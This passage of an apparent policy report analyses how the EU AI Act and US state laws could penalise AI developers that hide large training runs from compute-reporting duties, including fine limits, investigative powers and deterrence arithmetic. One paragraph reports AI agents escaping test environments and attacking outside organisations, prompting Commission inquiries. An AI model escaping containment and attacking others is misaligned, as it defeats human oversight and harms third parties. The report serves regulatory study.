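Before fining a provider, the Commission must open proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents cited in the findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

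The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act, which should include the duty to notify
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

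The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its parent company's. A group that sold its model through a small subsidiary might therefore argue that the limit was €15 million, and the Commission would have to argue that the parent was the real provider.

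The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period begins when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. A developer that never notifies is arguably still in breach, so the period would not have started. The developer could reply that its breach was complete when the two-week deadline passed.

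### Whether a cloud provider has to answer

Article 91 allows the Commission to question only the model's provider or its representative. In the running example, the Commission could order the developer to hand over its cloud bills but could not use Article 91 to make the cloud provider confirm them. If the developer altered the bills, the Commission would need the cloud provider's voluntary help to discover the change, and the cloud provider might refuse because of its contract with the developer.

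The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, the products built on models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office supervises systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data.

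These powers apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Renting out chips does not by itself make a company any of these. Some large cloud providers also sell AI systems, which makes them operators in that role, but this probably would not open their other customers' records to inspection.

The new powers might be more useful against the developer. If the developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office could inspect its premises on suspicion of a breach involving the chatbot and might come across training records. Article 75a allows the office to use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could include a case about a missing notification. But the developer could object that the office had used its powers over a product to investigate a model, and no court appears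 to have ruled on this.

### The EU record to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers have applied since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A fine for failing to report one of these models is therefore unlikely before then.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

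Sources also differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In Article 75a, which covers AI systems, a "simple request" is one that a company may decline to answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between voluntary and mandatory requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. The title is therefore weak evidence that the requests were voluntary.

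None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute or a missing notification, but the Commission has not published the requests themselves, so they may include such a question. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. That check would require an estimate of compute, but expecting companies to make an estimate is different from investigating whether an estimate is false.

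Later enforcement has concentrated on AI agents that escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learnt of some from the press. She said a formal investigation was still only a possibility.

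Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. This could affect compute reporting, because a developer accused of hiding an unreleased model would probably cite the statement along with the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026).

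By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a corrective measure under the AI Act. In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

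### Penalties and investigations in the American states

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or do not follow their own safety framework. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less also have to publish transparency reports, but the penalty does not cover them.

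New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's attorney general appears to have similar authority, with penalties in the low millions.

The law does not define how many violations one hidden run would involve. Suppose a large developer in California conceals a run, deploys the model and files nothing for a year. It would fail to publish a safety framework and a transparency report, and to send four quarterly summaries of internal risks. If a court treated each of the six missing documents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $6 million.

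None of the three laws provides for routine inspections of data centres, and the registration and audit rules in New York and Illinois work best on developers that have already identified themselves.

State attorneys general can also use their general investigative powers to subpoena documents and testimony about suspected breaches of the law. They can subpoena a company that is not a suspect, so California could demand a cloud provider's bills for a customer's account. The provider could challenge an excessive demand in court, and a subpoena would be difficult to enforce against a company abroad. Even so, a state may find it easier than the Commission to check a developer's figures against an independent record.

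No state appears to have penalised a developer under these laws so far, and the main duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until 2027. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying several states are investigating AI incidents, but she did not mention compute. No authority anywhere appears to have publicly brought a case for evading a compute report. Developers may be complying, evaders may have gone undetected, or it may be too early to tell.

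### The deterrence calculation

A simple way to estimate the threat of a fine is:

expected cost = probability of being caught and fined × size of the fine

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, the expected cost is €60 million. A company that cared only about this expected cost would hide a training run if doing so was worth more than €60 million to it.

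The 10% is an assumption, since there are no past cases from which to estimate it. The true probability combines several steps that could each fail. If half of hidden runs raise an alarm, investigators trace 40% of those to the right organisation, and half of the traced cases end in a fine, the result is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%

The fine would probably be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach. A fine of 20% of the maximum would be €120 million, which reduces the expected cost to €12 million. The Commission has shown that it is willing to fine large companies under other digital laws. It fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Temu €200 million in May under the Digital Services Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. But these cases concerned conduct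 that outsiders could see on public websites, which is easier to find than a hidden training run.

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so a 10% chance of receiving it has an expected cost of $100,000, which is tiny compared with a developer's budget. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million, and the maximum penalty is about 0.7% of that. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million would make the penalty 1.4% of the cost. Their estimate implies a price of about $1 an hour, which fits their description of their prices as optimistic. Newer chips may be cheaper per operation, while staff and failed experiments would add to the total.

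A developer that hides a training run gains by avoiding safety work, outside scrutiny or a delay to the product. The cost of the run measures its scale, not this gain, because the developer pays for the chips either way. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be for its expected cost to equal the gain, treating euros and dollars as equal.

| Gain from hiding the run | EU maximum of 600 million | California, six violations (6 million) |
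|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.8% | 83% |
| 60 million | 10% | Not enough even at 100% |
| 200 million | 33% | Not enough even at 100% |

Better detection therefore raises the expected penalty far more under the EU law than under California's. For the company in the example, each extra percentage point in the chance of being caught adds €6 million to the expected fine at the EU maximum. In California, it adds $10,000 for each violation. If the chance of being caught were 10%, California would need a penalty of more than $200 million to deter a developer that would gain $20 million.

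### What the calculation leaves out

If the Commission restricts a model or withdraws it from the EU market, the developer could lose more than it would from a fine. If the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it from a model in the EU, losing that income for three months costs €1 billion, minus any savings from not running the model. Even a 2% chance of that loss adds €20 million to the expected cost of evasion. But the Commission would find it hard to justify withdrawing a safe model over late paperwork, so the threat is strongest when the hidden model is also dangerous.

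A company could also suffer after the formal case ends. Under the European Commission's rules, if the Commission has designated a model on criteria other than the threshold, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

Business customers, investors and governments may avoid a developer that has lied to a regulator. This could hurt a company that sells to banks or public bodies more than a $1 million penalty would. But the effect is hard to predict, because customers may care little about an unreported compute total if the model works well, and a little-known company has less reputation to lose.

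Article 101 fines the provider, and the state penalties also fall on the developer. The manager who decides to hide a run may gain a promotion or valuable shares while the company pays the fine. Under American banking law, by contrast, a person who splits deposits to avoid a report can face up to five years in prison. A manager who lied to investigators could face separate criminal charges, which might deter managers more than any fine on the company.

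A developer that discovers an honest mistake months after its report was due might think it safer to say nothing, because a correction would alert the regulator. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider the duration of the breach and certain commitments by the provider when it sets a fine. This favours early correction but does not guarantee a lower fine. By contrast, EU competition law can give full immunity to the first cartel member to confess.

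By the same arithmetic, a developer with a 10% chance of a €600 million fine faces an expected cost of €60 million if it stays silent. Confessing makes a fine certain, so it is cheaper only if it reduces the fine to less than €60 million, a discount of more than 90%. Better detection would reduce the discount needed. If the chance of being caught were 50%, a discount of more than 50% would be enough.

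A regulator could offer such a discount to developers that correct a mistake before any inquiry begins. Extending it to deliberate evaders would be riskier, because a developer could hide a run, profit from the model and confess only when discovery seems likely. The regulator could ask for the original forecasts and job records with each correction to help it distinguish mistakes from deliberate evasion.
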